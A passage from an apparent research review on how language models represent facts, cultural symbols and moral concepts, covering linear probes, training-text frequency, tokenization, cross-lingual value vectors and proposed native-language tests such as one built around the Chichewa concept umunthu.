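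A different measure predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model only a name followed by "is known for" and used its hidden state to estimate which words it was likely to produce next. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked a fact about the person, such as their sport or native language. They conclude that a fact is easy to read linearly when it is prominent in the model's representation of the subject. On this account, frequency would matter mainly because it makes some associations prominent.

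Rohweder and colleagues also tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named every capital correctly, but the linear map got only 12 right. It succeeded for seven of the nine countries in the standard dataset and for five of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. With so few countries, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. When the link between a country and its capital was weak, the map sometimes gave a more famous city with ties to the country. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it gave Paris.

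Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, give one reason why linear encoding matters even if models can recall facts without it. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab". They trained models on some of the places without explaining the rule, then checked whether a model that had learned to answer "crab" for Paris also answered "crab" for Munich.

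Models did this much better for relations that a linear probe could read before the new training. Within each of 11 models, the correlation between linear readability and performance across 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. So a model can recall a fact reliably and still be unable to build on it. For a developer who wants to teach a model about a community's norms, this suggests that new training would generalize further where the model already encodes related knowledge linearly, though nobody has tested this with norms.

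### From facts to moral concepts

Merullo and colleagues restricted their main analysis to facts because facts are easier to count, and left other relations to later work. Applying their result to moral concepts is therefore an inference. A text that mentions both France and Paris usually has something to do with Paris being in France. Models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't determine "man" in the way "France" determines "Paris".

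Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit, and found a correlation of only 0.42. One of these relations linked tasks to the people who do them. The researchers point out that texts with both "researching history" and "historian" account for a small part of what a model learns about historians. They warn against treating such relations like factual ones.

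The counting problem is worse for morality, because it isn't obvious which pairs of words a researcher should count. A text that contains both "eating meat" and "wrong" might condemn eating meat, defend it, or report that Brahmins consider it wrong for a son in mourning. A reader can also learn something about loyalty from a story about a man whose brothers stop speaking to him after he sells the family land, even if the story contains no moral words.

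Unlike the question of a country's capital, the question of which acts are unfair also has countless correct answers. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) compared many kinds of word relations in three small models. Relations with one answer per word, such as singular to plural, were almost perfectly linear, while those with several possible answers were hard to approximate with a linear map. A linear map from "unfair" to examples of unfair acts should therefore work badly, however much text there is.

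A map in the other direction, from acts to the judgment "unfair", has many subjects and one answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations with many subjects per answer tended to have more faithful maps, but the correlation was weak (0.36) and could be due to chance. But an act may call for more than one judgment. Many people would call a manager who promotes his nephew unfair, and some would also call him loyal.

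These difficulties concern linear maps between pairs of terms and don't show that models fail to encode moral concepts linearly. Yu and colleagues, for example, built concept vectors for five moral foundations and used them to change models' answers. None of these studies has measured how the quality of such vectors varies with the amount of relevant text. Researchers could do this with OLMo, whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public, by tagging passages about each moral concern in several languages and testing the vectors at each checkpoint.

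### Country names in an early model

The idea that rich countries get richer representations comes from two studies of BERT by the same team. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's total economic output, which depends partly on population, and how often its name occurred in BERT's training text.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two countries' hidden states align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.610 among the rarest tenth of names and 0.582 among the most common tenth, and frequency explained only 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to the others. France and Haiti differed much more than this overall pattern suggests. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

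The difference in recognition was larger. Zhou and colleagues hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT to fill them in. BERT was right 42% of the time for countries named often in its training text and 26% of the time for those named rarely. Each of 134 countries was the correct answer equally often, so any ten would have received about 7% of the guesses if BERT had favored none. The ten countries it guessed most received 25%, and the ten it guessed least received 2%. A version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 more languages had a similar gap, probably because most of the added text was also about well-documented places.

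The earlier study, *Frequency-based Distortions*, looked at how much the hidden state of a country's name varies from sentence to sentence. For each country, Zhou and colleagues took ten hidden states and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing them. The radii were about 15% smaller for African countries than for North American ones. This gap could partly reflect journalists writing about African countries in fewer contexts, but it was still 13% when they put all the names into the same sentences, such as "This year I want to visit [country name] and try their local cuisine."

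In a further experiment, researchers placed words in 30 fixed sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's hidden state. The error rate was 4.5% for words that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the training text, and below 0.07% for words that appeared more than 100,000 times. The hidden states of frequent words therefore contained more information about the surrounding sentence.

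This also explains how a rare word can be easy to identify and still poorly represented. In the same study, a probe that identified words from their hidden states made far fewer errors on rare words than on very common ones. If the hidden states of "Haiti" hardly change from one sentence to the next, they form a tight cluster that the probe can easily separate from those of 999 randomly chosen words, most of them unrelated to countries. But the cluster may still lie close to those of many other countries and contain little information specific to Haiti. Similarly, someone who knows only that Eswatini is a country in southern Africa will recognize the name but can't say how Eswatini differs from Lesotho.

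Moral probes can have the same problem. A probe could separate sentences about a Brahmin mourning rule from neutral sentences with perfect accuracy even if the model represented the rule only as a generic religious taboo. A better test would be whether the probe can distinguish the rule from similar ones, such as Jewish mourning customs or Hindu rules for other occasions.

### Foods, clothing and borrowed symbols

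*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* gives the broadest evidence on frequency and cultural associations. The study examined what a model writes about food and clothing, not its hidden states. For each of 110 cultures, the researchers gave OLMo-7B prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations per topic. They then used another model to extract the foods and garments, which they call symbols.

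The researchers then traced each symbol to the training text with a method called MEMOed. For each culture, it finds documents in which the symbol appears near the culture's name and other cultures get little attention. The culture's score is the share of all documents containing the symbol that meet these conditions. If the score is much higher than those of the other cultures for which the model produced the symbol, the method counts the symbol as memorized for that culture. Miso soup is one such symbol.

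Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized symbols, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Ninety-seven of the 110 cultures had at least one memorized food, but only 45 had a memorized garment. Generic symbols, such as chicken, rice and jeans, which the model produced for at least half of all cultures, appeared in 79% of the answers about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorized symbols made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

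The model also attributed symbols of frequently mentioned cultures to those mentioned less often, for example by describing South Koreans in kimonos. The more documents on a topic mentioned a culture, the more often the model attributed that culture's memorized symbols to others (a correlation of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

Some of these associations are accurate. The study counts biryani as an Indian symbol that the model extends to Pakistan, and the hijab as an Iranian one that it extends to Saudi Arabia, but biryani is also part of Pakistani culture and the hijab part of Saudi culture. The score is biased toward cultures that people write about more, because these usually share more documents with any given dish. This probably inflates the correlations. Still, when people born in eight of the countries judged which symbols were emblematic of their culture, their answers agreed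 fairly well with the method's classifications, especially for clothing.

Both patterns could also occur with moral concepts. A model might say that every rarely documented community values "family and respect", the moral counterpart of chicken and rice. Or it might explain a Korean family's quarrel in terms of Japanese ideas about shame. The study can't show whether this happens. A wrong moral concept would also be harder to notice than the wrong clothing, such as a kimono in Seoul.

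### When frequent words do worse

So far, more training text has meant better encoding, apart from a few forgotten facts. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found a more serious exception. They built CAMeL-2, a test with 58,086 names of people, places, foods, sports clubs and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in Arabic and English. In the main task, a model reads a short text and must pick out the name.

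In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B identified 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English versions of the same texts, it identified about 99% of both. The model had trouble with Arab place names only in Arabic. Even in Arabic, it did slightly better on Arab drinks than on Western ones, so the gap did not extend to every category.

Naous and Xu then counted how often the Arab names occurred in a large web corpus, which stood in for the models' unpublished training text. Models did badly on some very rare names and best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. Above a million occurrences, accuracy fell, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

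The main reason seems to be that many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube* is also the Arabic adjective for "flipped", so a high count for the word is a poor measure of how often a model has read about the dish. Among frequent Arab place names, models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on those with another meaning in Arabic, while most models came close to 90% on the rest. Western names in Arabic are transliterations, so they seldom have a second meaning. Some of the apparent preference for Western culture may therefore be difficulty with ambiguous words.

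Multilingual models also train on Persian, Urdu and other languages that use the Arabic script, which adds to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was lower for Arab places and foods whose names were more common in these other languages.

The tokenizer makes this worse. It gives frequent strings their own tokens, so *makloube* the dish and *makloube* the adjective may enter the model as the same single token, and later layers have to use context to distinguish them. Models did worst on names that were a single token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names that the tokenizer split into several. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and those with very large ones, which have more whole-word tokens, did worse. This complicates the common proposal to give underrepresented languages more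 tokens of their own.

In BERT, by contrast, countries whose names were single tokens tended to be well documented. The two findings are compatible because "Uzbekistan" has only one meaning. Zhou and colleagues also found that splitting names can distort measurements. When they represented a name by averaging the hidden states of its pieces, names with more pieces had much smaller vectors (a correlation of −0.92). When they used only the first piece, the correlation became slightly positive. Tokenizers usually split words from low-resource languages into more pieces, so differences in hidden states across languages may partly reflect tokenization.

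Many moral words have several meanings. In English, "fair" can also describe weather or hair, or refer to a carnival. In Arabic, the word for justice is usually written without short vowels, which makes it look the same as a verb meaning "to adjust". Raw word counts would therefore overstate how much moral text is in a model's training data, and by different amounts in different languages.

More text seems to make a concept clearer only when it uses the word in the relevant sense, together with the things the word applies to. Such text probably helps most when a model has little of it, since the linear maps for facts were already close to perfect above a certain frequency. For a moral concept from a small community, a few thousand passages in which members argue about what it requires might help more than millions of additional uses of an ambiguous word. This prediction extrapolates from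 findings about places, dishes and capitals, and it could be wrong if models encode moral concepts differently.

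## How moral concepts are encoded in English and in other languages

Research has followed English moral concepts through early pretraining, and one study has compared value concepts in 16 languages with very different amounts of training text. These are the closest evidence on how the encoding of moral concepts depends on the amount of text.

### How early English moral concepts appear

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, over its first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, the study tested whether a linear probe could distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed by a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the layers was 59% before training, 73% after 1,000 steps and 94% after 4,000, and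 it hardly changed after that.

Vocabulary explains much of this. A simple classifier that looks only at which words occur, without a language model, gets 86% on the same kind of sentences. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs, in which the words that differ are mild on their own and the context decides which act is better. One pair contrasts lying to one's parents to protect a brother with lying to them to humiliate him. Another contrasts giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger with giving it to a wealthy one. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of the four kinds of pairs and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no distinguishing words with the others. In the fully trained model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier.

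This probe had to separate better acts from worse ones, which most moral probes don't have to do. The model also learned this distinction early. Accuracy on the kind of pair the probe had not seen rose from 55% before training to about 82% by step 9,000, and then stayed there.

### Six foundations, six directions

In a later study, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) and compared the directions of their weights. The cosine similarity between probes would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the six concepts had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built in the same way for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment.

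The model has separate directions for care, loyalty and other moral concepts, and these share a component that the directions for non-moral concepts lack. That component may be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal or cruelty are more emotional than their neutral counterparts. A control set of emotional but non-moral concepts would settle this, but the study did not include one.

The choice of neutral sentences can change the result. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences instead of matching each sentence with its own counterpart. This raised the concepts' average similarity to 0.53, twice that of the moral foundations. A comparison of foundations across languages would therefore need neutral sentences that are equally well matched in each language.

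Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, resemble each other more than they resemble loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. The directions for these six foundations did not divide this way at any layer. Six directions are too few for the statistical test to rule the division out, but the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, contains one foundation from each side of it.

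The study also included 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. If the model encoded the nurse's dilemma as a simple mix of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane spanned by those two directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Most of the rest may reflect the narrative style of the dilemmas or the conflict itself. This limits what researchers can learn about populations from foundation probes, because two communities can agree that care and authority both matter and still disagree about what the nurse should have done.

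A foundation's direction also depends on the sentences used to build it. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity between the two directions for the same foundation was 0.07 for authority, and the highest, for liberty, was 0.21. With only five scenarios per foundation, the second set was bound to be noisy. Still, two English test sets for the same concept gave directions that barely aligned, so a low similarity between an English direction and a Swahili one would not by itself mean that the model encodes two different concepts.

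### Everyday moral language and tests of influence

A language model wrote most of the sentences for the foundation probes, and they are much tidier than what people write when they argue about right and wrong. Yu and colleagues built each of their concept vectors from about 200 short scenarios and tested the vectors on Reddit posts that human readers had labeled by foundation. They used 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and scored each post by how far the hidden state at its last token extended in the vector's direction.

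In the base models, scores for posts about a foundation differed from scores for baseline texts about ordinary social norms by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the low end, a post about the foundation may outscore a baseline text only about 55% of the time, when chance is 50%. In the typical base model, authority was the clearest foundation and loyalty the least clear. Even in English, then, moral concepts are much harder to detect in everyday writing than the near-perfect scores on matched sentences suggest.

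Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine what makes up the vectors that had shifted answers to a moral questionnaire. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some of the features closest to the care vector responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding just the ten closest features moved the answers more than adding the whole vector.

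The same interventions shifted answers to a different values questionnaire and to a question about political ideology. So a vector labeled "authority" represents more than authority, perhaps because respect for authority and conservative views often appear together in the training text. If they go together less often in other societies, a vector built from English text would reflect an American association.

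After post-training, the vectors moved answers more in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but two to four times less in the Qwen models. The results of comparisons between languages can therefore depend on which developer's post-trained model a researcher picks. All of these experiments used English text.

### Whether English is far above any frequency limit

The early plateau suggests that common English moral concepts appear in training text far more often than any minimum a model needs to recognize them. OLMo-2 1B processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so after 4,000 steps it had processed about 8.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of its eventual 2.2 trillion. A word that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about 8,400 times by then, and about two million times by the end of training. Even on the harder pairs, accuracy rose only from 83% at 76 billion tokens to 85% at 2.2 trillion,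 which is 29 times as much text.

A probe that is already about 95% accurate has little room to improve, so the model could keep learning with little change in accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by adding random noise to the hidden states and recording how much it took to bring accuracy below 60%. The amount needed kept changing long after accuracy had leveled off. But the numbers in the hidden states also differed in size from layer to layer, and once the noise was scaled to match, the amount needed stayed nearly flat, so by this measure too, most of the learning was over early.

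These results apply to broad categories. Each foundation probe pools many words and situations, so a model can score high on sanctity as a whole and still encode a particular purity rule poorly. The Brahmin mourning rule, for example, may well be below the threshold in English text, even if "sacred" and "defiled" are far above it.

The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. Reblitz-Richardson took the model at step 1,000 and trained copies of it on three small collections: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise, though its difference from the copy trained on fables was barely significant once the noise was scaled. The copy trained on Darwin did at least as well as the one trained on fables, so the experiment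 gives no reason to think that moral stories help more than other natural text. The results do suggest that repeated moral statements help less than either.

By the same calculation, small languages would get very little training. Two trillion tokens of BLOOM's mix would contain only enough Swahili for about 140 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, and not enough Chichewa for one. If models learned moral concepts separately in each language, they would learn almost none in Chichewa. Any success in Chichewa would have to come mostly from what they learned in other languages.

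### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of this. It examines seven value concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (duty-based ethics), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. The examples for the first three came from a dataset of moral judgments, and those for fairness came from a dataset about social stereotypes. The last three concern the safety of a model's output more than morality in general.

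The team used nine models from three families with very different training data. LLaMA2-chat was trained mostly on English, Qwen-chat mostly on English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, on a more balanced mix of languages. The study covered 16 languages, from English to Chichewa.

Each item is a pair of texts at opposite ends of a concept. For harmfulness, one pair consists of requests for tutorials on making a breakfast and on making a bomb. The researchers run both texts through the model and save the hidden state of the last token of each, *r⁺* for the positive text and *r⁻* for the negative one. The concept vector for a language is the average difference over all *N* training pairs in that language:

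*v = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)*

To test the vector, they take new pairs and check whether *v · r⁺* is greater than *v · r⁻*. The recognition accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds, and guessing would give 50%. They repeat this at every layer and report the accuracy at the best layer.

The lowest accuracy for any language in a model's training data was 65%, for Chichewa in BLOOMZ-560M, the smallest model. BLOOMZ-7B1, which is about 13 times as large, exceeded 81% in 10 of its 12 training languages. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models encode value concepts in many languages, and that larger models and more text both help.

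The two figures come from models of different sizes, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of having little text. The evidence for Chichewa in the small model is also weaker than the 65% score may suggest. Picking the best of many layers raises the score even if no layer contains useful information. A probe on an untrained OLMo-2 1B scored 59% on English moral sentences, though with a different method. Xu and colleagues use 65% as their threshold for a concept being present, but it is also the lowest score they found, so no training language could have failed the test.

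Even so, 65% is surprisingly high for a language with so little training text. The models also had some success in languages that the developers did not list in the training data. Both results fit the idea that models apply concepts learned in one language to sentences in another.

The vectors partly support this idea. For each pair of languages, Xu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors for the same concept. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the vectors were least similar to those of other languages for the four languages with the least training text: Tamil (0.50% of the text), Telugu (0.19%), Swahili (0.015%) and Chichewa. Vectors for languages with 1.10% to 30.04% of the text were more similar to each other, with the unexplained exception of Spanish.

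But related languages resembled each other even when both were rare. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages, had very similar vectors, as did Swahili and Chichewa, both Bantu languages. Across all pairs of languages, the correlation between family relationship and vector similarity was close to zero in most models, but it rose to between 0.36 and 0.78 when the researchers compared only pairs with similar amounts of text. A rare language may therefore get some of its concepts from a related language with more text, and Chichewa may gain more from additional Swahili text than from additional French.

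Cosine similarity measures how closely a concept's vectors match across languages, so a low similarity doesn't mean that the concept is unclear. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the English vectors differed from those of the other languages, which were more alike. But about 90% of the model's training text was English, so it is unlikely to encode English moral concepts badly. A language's vectors can differ from the rest because the model represents that language unusually well or because it represents it poorly.

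Transfer between languages is a better guide. Xu and colleagues took the vector from one language, used it to sort pairs in another, and compared its accuracy with that of the second language's own vector. In LLaMA2 and Qwen, vectors from the dominant languages often worked better in other languages than those languages' own vectors did, and the reverse was less common. In BLOOMZ-7B1, transfer was fairly balanced, except that the rarest languages still benefited more from other languages' vectors than other languages did from theirs. Some of this pattern is expected because a language with a poor vector of its own has more room to improve, but Xu and colleagues report that differences in accuracy do not fully explain it.

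When an English vector sorts Chichewa sentences better than a Chichewa vector does, the hidden states of those sentences must contain the moral distinction along the English direction. For these sentences, having little Chichewa training text does less damage than a simple frequency threshold would predict, but the model learned the distinction it applies to them mostly from English.

### Sharing between languages in newer models

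The models in that study date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may share more across languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared which concepts become active for sentences in very different languages. Its index of sharing was near zero for GPT-2 (an old and mostly English model), 0.024 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.049 for Qwen3-4B. The paper attributes these differences to training, but it covered concepts in general, not moral ones.

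*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports much closer agreement for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. The similarity between the Javanese sentiment vector and one pooled from several languages was 0.937 in Qwen 3 and 0.970 in Llama 3.2. Comparing with a pooled vector tends to give a higher similarity, because averaging removes much of what is specific to each language. Sentiment is also simpler than morality, and probably easier to translate. "Terrible food" means much the same everywhere, but people can fully understand the description of an act and still disagree about whether it is unfair.

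Nobody appears to have repeated the moral comparison on recent models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) builds moral vectors from English scenarios but leaves open whether they would influence a model prompted in another language.

### Test sentences that began in English

The main objection to the 16-language study is that Xu and colleagues took English datasets and translated them into the other 15 languages with Google Translate. A high score in Chichewa therefore means that the model recognizes concepts from English datasets in Chichewa words. It is little evidence of how well the model encodes the concepts that Chichewa speakers use among themselves. The study set out to compare languages, not cultures, so this is more a limit on what others can conclude from it than a mistake.

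Translation could bias the results in either direction. Google Translate probably makes more errors in Chichewa than in French, which would lower the Chichewa score even if the model encoded both languages equally well. But machine translations also tend to follow the structure of the original, and a Chichewa sentence that reads like English may be easier for a model trained mostly on English than one a Malawian would write. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the size of the gap between languages is hard to interpret.

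*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) gives reason to worry less about translation errors. The study used a language model to translate into Polish about 50,000 English social media posts that human annotators had labeled by moral foundation. A classifier then predicted these labels from numerical representations of the posts in each language. Its scores for the two languages typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.02, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The translations preserved the overall structure least well for a set of posts with a lot of vulgarity and African American English. Errors are likely to matter more for smaller languages such as Chichewa, which has far less text online than Polish.

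Even a well-translated dataset keeps the moral judgments of the people who labeled the original. The people who labeled the posts read them in English, so Skórski showed that a classifier can recover their judgments from Polish text, but not that Polish readers would have judged the posts the same way. The pair about the last loaf of bread has the same problem. Giving the loaf to a hungry stranger is labeled as better than giving it to a wealthy one, but in a community where a host owes food to any guest, the second act may be just as good. A model that had learned that community's norm well would lose points for it, even if the translation were perfect.

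A translated test also leaves out concepts that the English datasets lack. For example, Malawians use the word *umunthu* for a moral ideal. *Umunthu, Covid-19 and mental health in Malawi* (Kainja, Ndasauka and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a worldview in which "an individual is human as they relate to others". The word comes from *munthu*, "a person", and literally means "being a person", as *Can African Feet Divorce Western Shoes?* explains. Items about utilitarianism or stereotypes could all be translated correctly and still reveal nothing about how a model represents *umunthu*.

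Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that some concepts cannot be translated adequately. They describe a concept as a cloud of points, with one hidden state for each context in which people use the word. A translation can match the center of the cloud without preserving its internal structure. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, roughly "you've worked hard", which has four distinct uses that depend on matters such as social rank and indebtedness. The English phrase "worked hard" lacks these distinctions.

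Their examples are honorifics and similar expressions, and they have not tested moral terms. If they are right, though, the objection applies to the measuring method as well as to the sentences. A concept vector is the difference between two averages, so it reflects the center of each cloud of data points but not the cloud's shape. Two languages could have almost identical fairness vectors even if their speakers distinguish between kinds of unfairness quite differently.

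### What a test built from native moral terms would need

A better test would begin with speakers rather than a dataset. To learn how well a model encodes *umunthu*, a team could ask Malawians of different ages, regions and religions to describe, in Chichewa and in their own words, acts that show *umunthu* and acts that show a lack of it. Other speakers would then label the descriptions without seeing the first group's answers. The team would record disagreements, since a model should not lose points on cases where speakers disagree.

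The probe should have to separate *umunthu* from similar ideas, such as politeness, generosity or obedience to elders, not just from neutral text. The team would also need to run a word-based classifier on each set, because some sets are easier than others to classify from words alone. Such a classifier scored 86% on the simple English pairs and 63% on the harder ones.

To separate the effect of the language from that of the concept, the team would need four sets of sentences:

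| Who wrote the items | Version in Chichewa | Version in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chichewa speakers | Original | Human translation |
| English speakers | Human translation | Original |

Xu and colleagues tested only the bottom row, using machine translations. If a model did worse on the Chichewa originals than on the English items translated into Chichewa, it would encode native concepts less clearly than imported ones in the same language. If it did equally badly on the English versions of the Chichewa items, poor knowledge of Chichewa could not fully explain the result. If it did equally well on all four sets, the objection to translated items would be much weaker.

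The test would have to be fairly large. With 400 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points for one language and between five and six for the difference between two languages. Many published moral probes have used far fewer items. Writing several hundred careful pairs per concept is a substantial project for a language with few trained annotators.

Accuracy and transfer would be better measures than cosine similarity, because the items would differ between languages, and even two sets of English items for the same foundation gave poorly aligned directions. The format of the items also matters. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) tested a translation model on 101 everyday concepts in 135 languages. Differences between languages accounted for 25.7% of the variation in hidden states when each word stood alone, but only 3.8%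 when the words appeared in the same English sentence. Inserting Chichewa moral terms into an English template would therefore make the two languages look more alike than they are.

Even the analysis tools can favor English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders trained only on English represent rare features of other languages weakly or not at all. A researcher who used one to search for *umunthu* might find nothing, even if the model encoded the concept well.

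*Umunthu* may also be too easy a test case. It is the Malawian form of *ubuntu*, a concept that has related names in several Bantu languages and its own literature in English. A model could learn a textbook definition from that literature without learning how people apply the word, for example to a neighbor who missed a funeral. A good test would therefore include moral terms that outsiders have seldom written about.

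### The closest attempts so far

No published study of hidden states appears to use items of this kind, but several projects use parts of the design. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) includes moral judgments collected from speakers of six languages, though it tests models' answers rather than their hidden states. All six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian, are widely spoken.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026) is a safety test for African languages. People wrote the questions it is based on, but it relies heavily on model-generated text and translation. One human validator checked a subset covering four languages, and no expert checked the other seven. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of available expert native speakers, which a probing study would also face.

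Hsieh and Lian describe BETEL, a test under development that draws on everyday life in Taiwan. In one item, the model is given an expression in Taiwanese Hokkien and five situations, and has to recognize where the expression belongs. In another, it has to interpret a speaker's repeated pauses in a conversation about an Indigenous festival. These items concern cultural competence in general, and the team has not yet published systematic results. The format would suit moral terms, since knowing when people would call an act shameful is a large part of knowing what "shameful" means.

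*Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues, 2018) is older than any of these studies but offers the most practical model. The researchers translated an English list of moral words with a partly automated method, then asked Japanese participants to describe situations that followed or violated each of the five foundations. The descriptions could be sorted into the right categories using the translated words. But how often participants used a foundation's words correlated with their scores on a moral questionnaire only for harm and fairness. The categories also came from the English theory, so the test could not detect a Japanese moral concern outside the five foundations. A team that collected such descriptions in Chichewa and let participants name the moral concerns themselves would have the native sentences that the 16-language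 study lacked.

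## Whether knowledge of less-documented cultures is missing or stored but not expressed

When a model gives a poor answer about a less-documented culture, it may never have learned the right answer, or it may have learned it but produced something else. The studies that try to distinguish these explanations test cultural knowledge, such as foods, names, gods and exam questions, rather than moral concepts. Only one, a study of individual neurons, measures anything close to morality, with tests of etiquette and survey values.

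Suppose someone asks a model in Amharic what children usually eat for lunch, and it answers "sandwiches". If its training data included hardly any text about Ethiopian food, the knowledge is missing, and the developer has to add such text or give the model a source to consult. But if the model names injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, as soon as the prompt mentions Ethiopia, the knowledge was stored but not expressed. A developer could then get better answers by changing the prompt, training the model to use the question's language as a cue to the culture, or adjusting its hidden states while it answers.

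A developer who misjudges whether knowledge is missing or stored but not expressed might pay for training text that the model doesn't need, or prompt the model for knowledge it lacks. In the second case, the model may substitute details from a better-known culture, as OLMo-7B did when it described South Koreans wearing kimonos.

### Reading hidden states in words

A linear probe can only sort hidden states into categories that researchers chose in advance. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *CulTrace*, used a more flexible tool, a second language model trained to describe hidden states in words. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who studied moral foundations.)

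The model under study reads a question such as "What is a common school cafeteria food in Ethiopia?", followed by an instruction to answer with a single term. The researchers save the hidden states of the instruction at every layer, but not those of the question, so that a second model, the decoder, cannot simply read the question back. They then put the saved states into the decoder in place of a row of placeholder tokens and ask it, for example, "What is the assistant thinking about?" Because hidden states differ from layer to layer, they trained a small set of extra weights for each layer.

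One question was about popular snacks in South Korean shopping malls. For the first few layers, the decoder produced irrelevant sentences about infinity and time. It mentioned a snack at layer 8, a Japanese snack from layers 10 to 14, and Korean snacks at layer 18. At layer 22 it named *hotteok*, a filled pancake, which the model then gave as its answer.

To check the method, the researchers asked the decoder for the model's answer and the reason behind it, then compared its reply with the explanation the model later wrote. From layer 6 onwards, the two matched better than when the decoder received hidden states from science questions. So the decoder draws on the hidden states, though some of its sentences may still be inaccurate.

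Yu and colleagues applied the method to English questions about everyday life in ten countries. The table's second column gives the average layer at which the right culture first appeared in the decoder's descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The other columns give the share of correct answers, averaged over all layers, from a separate test in which they asked the decoder directly which culture the model was representing.

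| Culture | First layer, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Ministral-8B | Accuracy, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 0.506 | 0.360 | 0.622 |
| United States | 13.2 | 0.377 | 0.515 | 0.235 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 0.498 | 0.322 | 0.429 |
| Indonesia | 15.6 | 0.476 | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Greece | 15.8 | 0.527 | 0.319 | 0.374 |
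| Iran | 16.5 | 0.404 | 0.259 | 0.450 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 0.444 | 0.322 | 0.344 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 0.218 | 0.095 | 0.121 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.032 |

Algeria and Azerbaijan come last on every measure, which fits the idea that models encode less-documented cultures less clearly. But the two kinds of measure overlap, because a culture that first appears in a late layer has fewer layers left in which the decoder can identify it.

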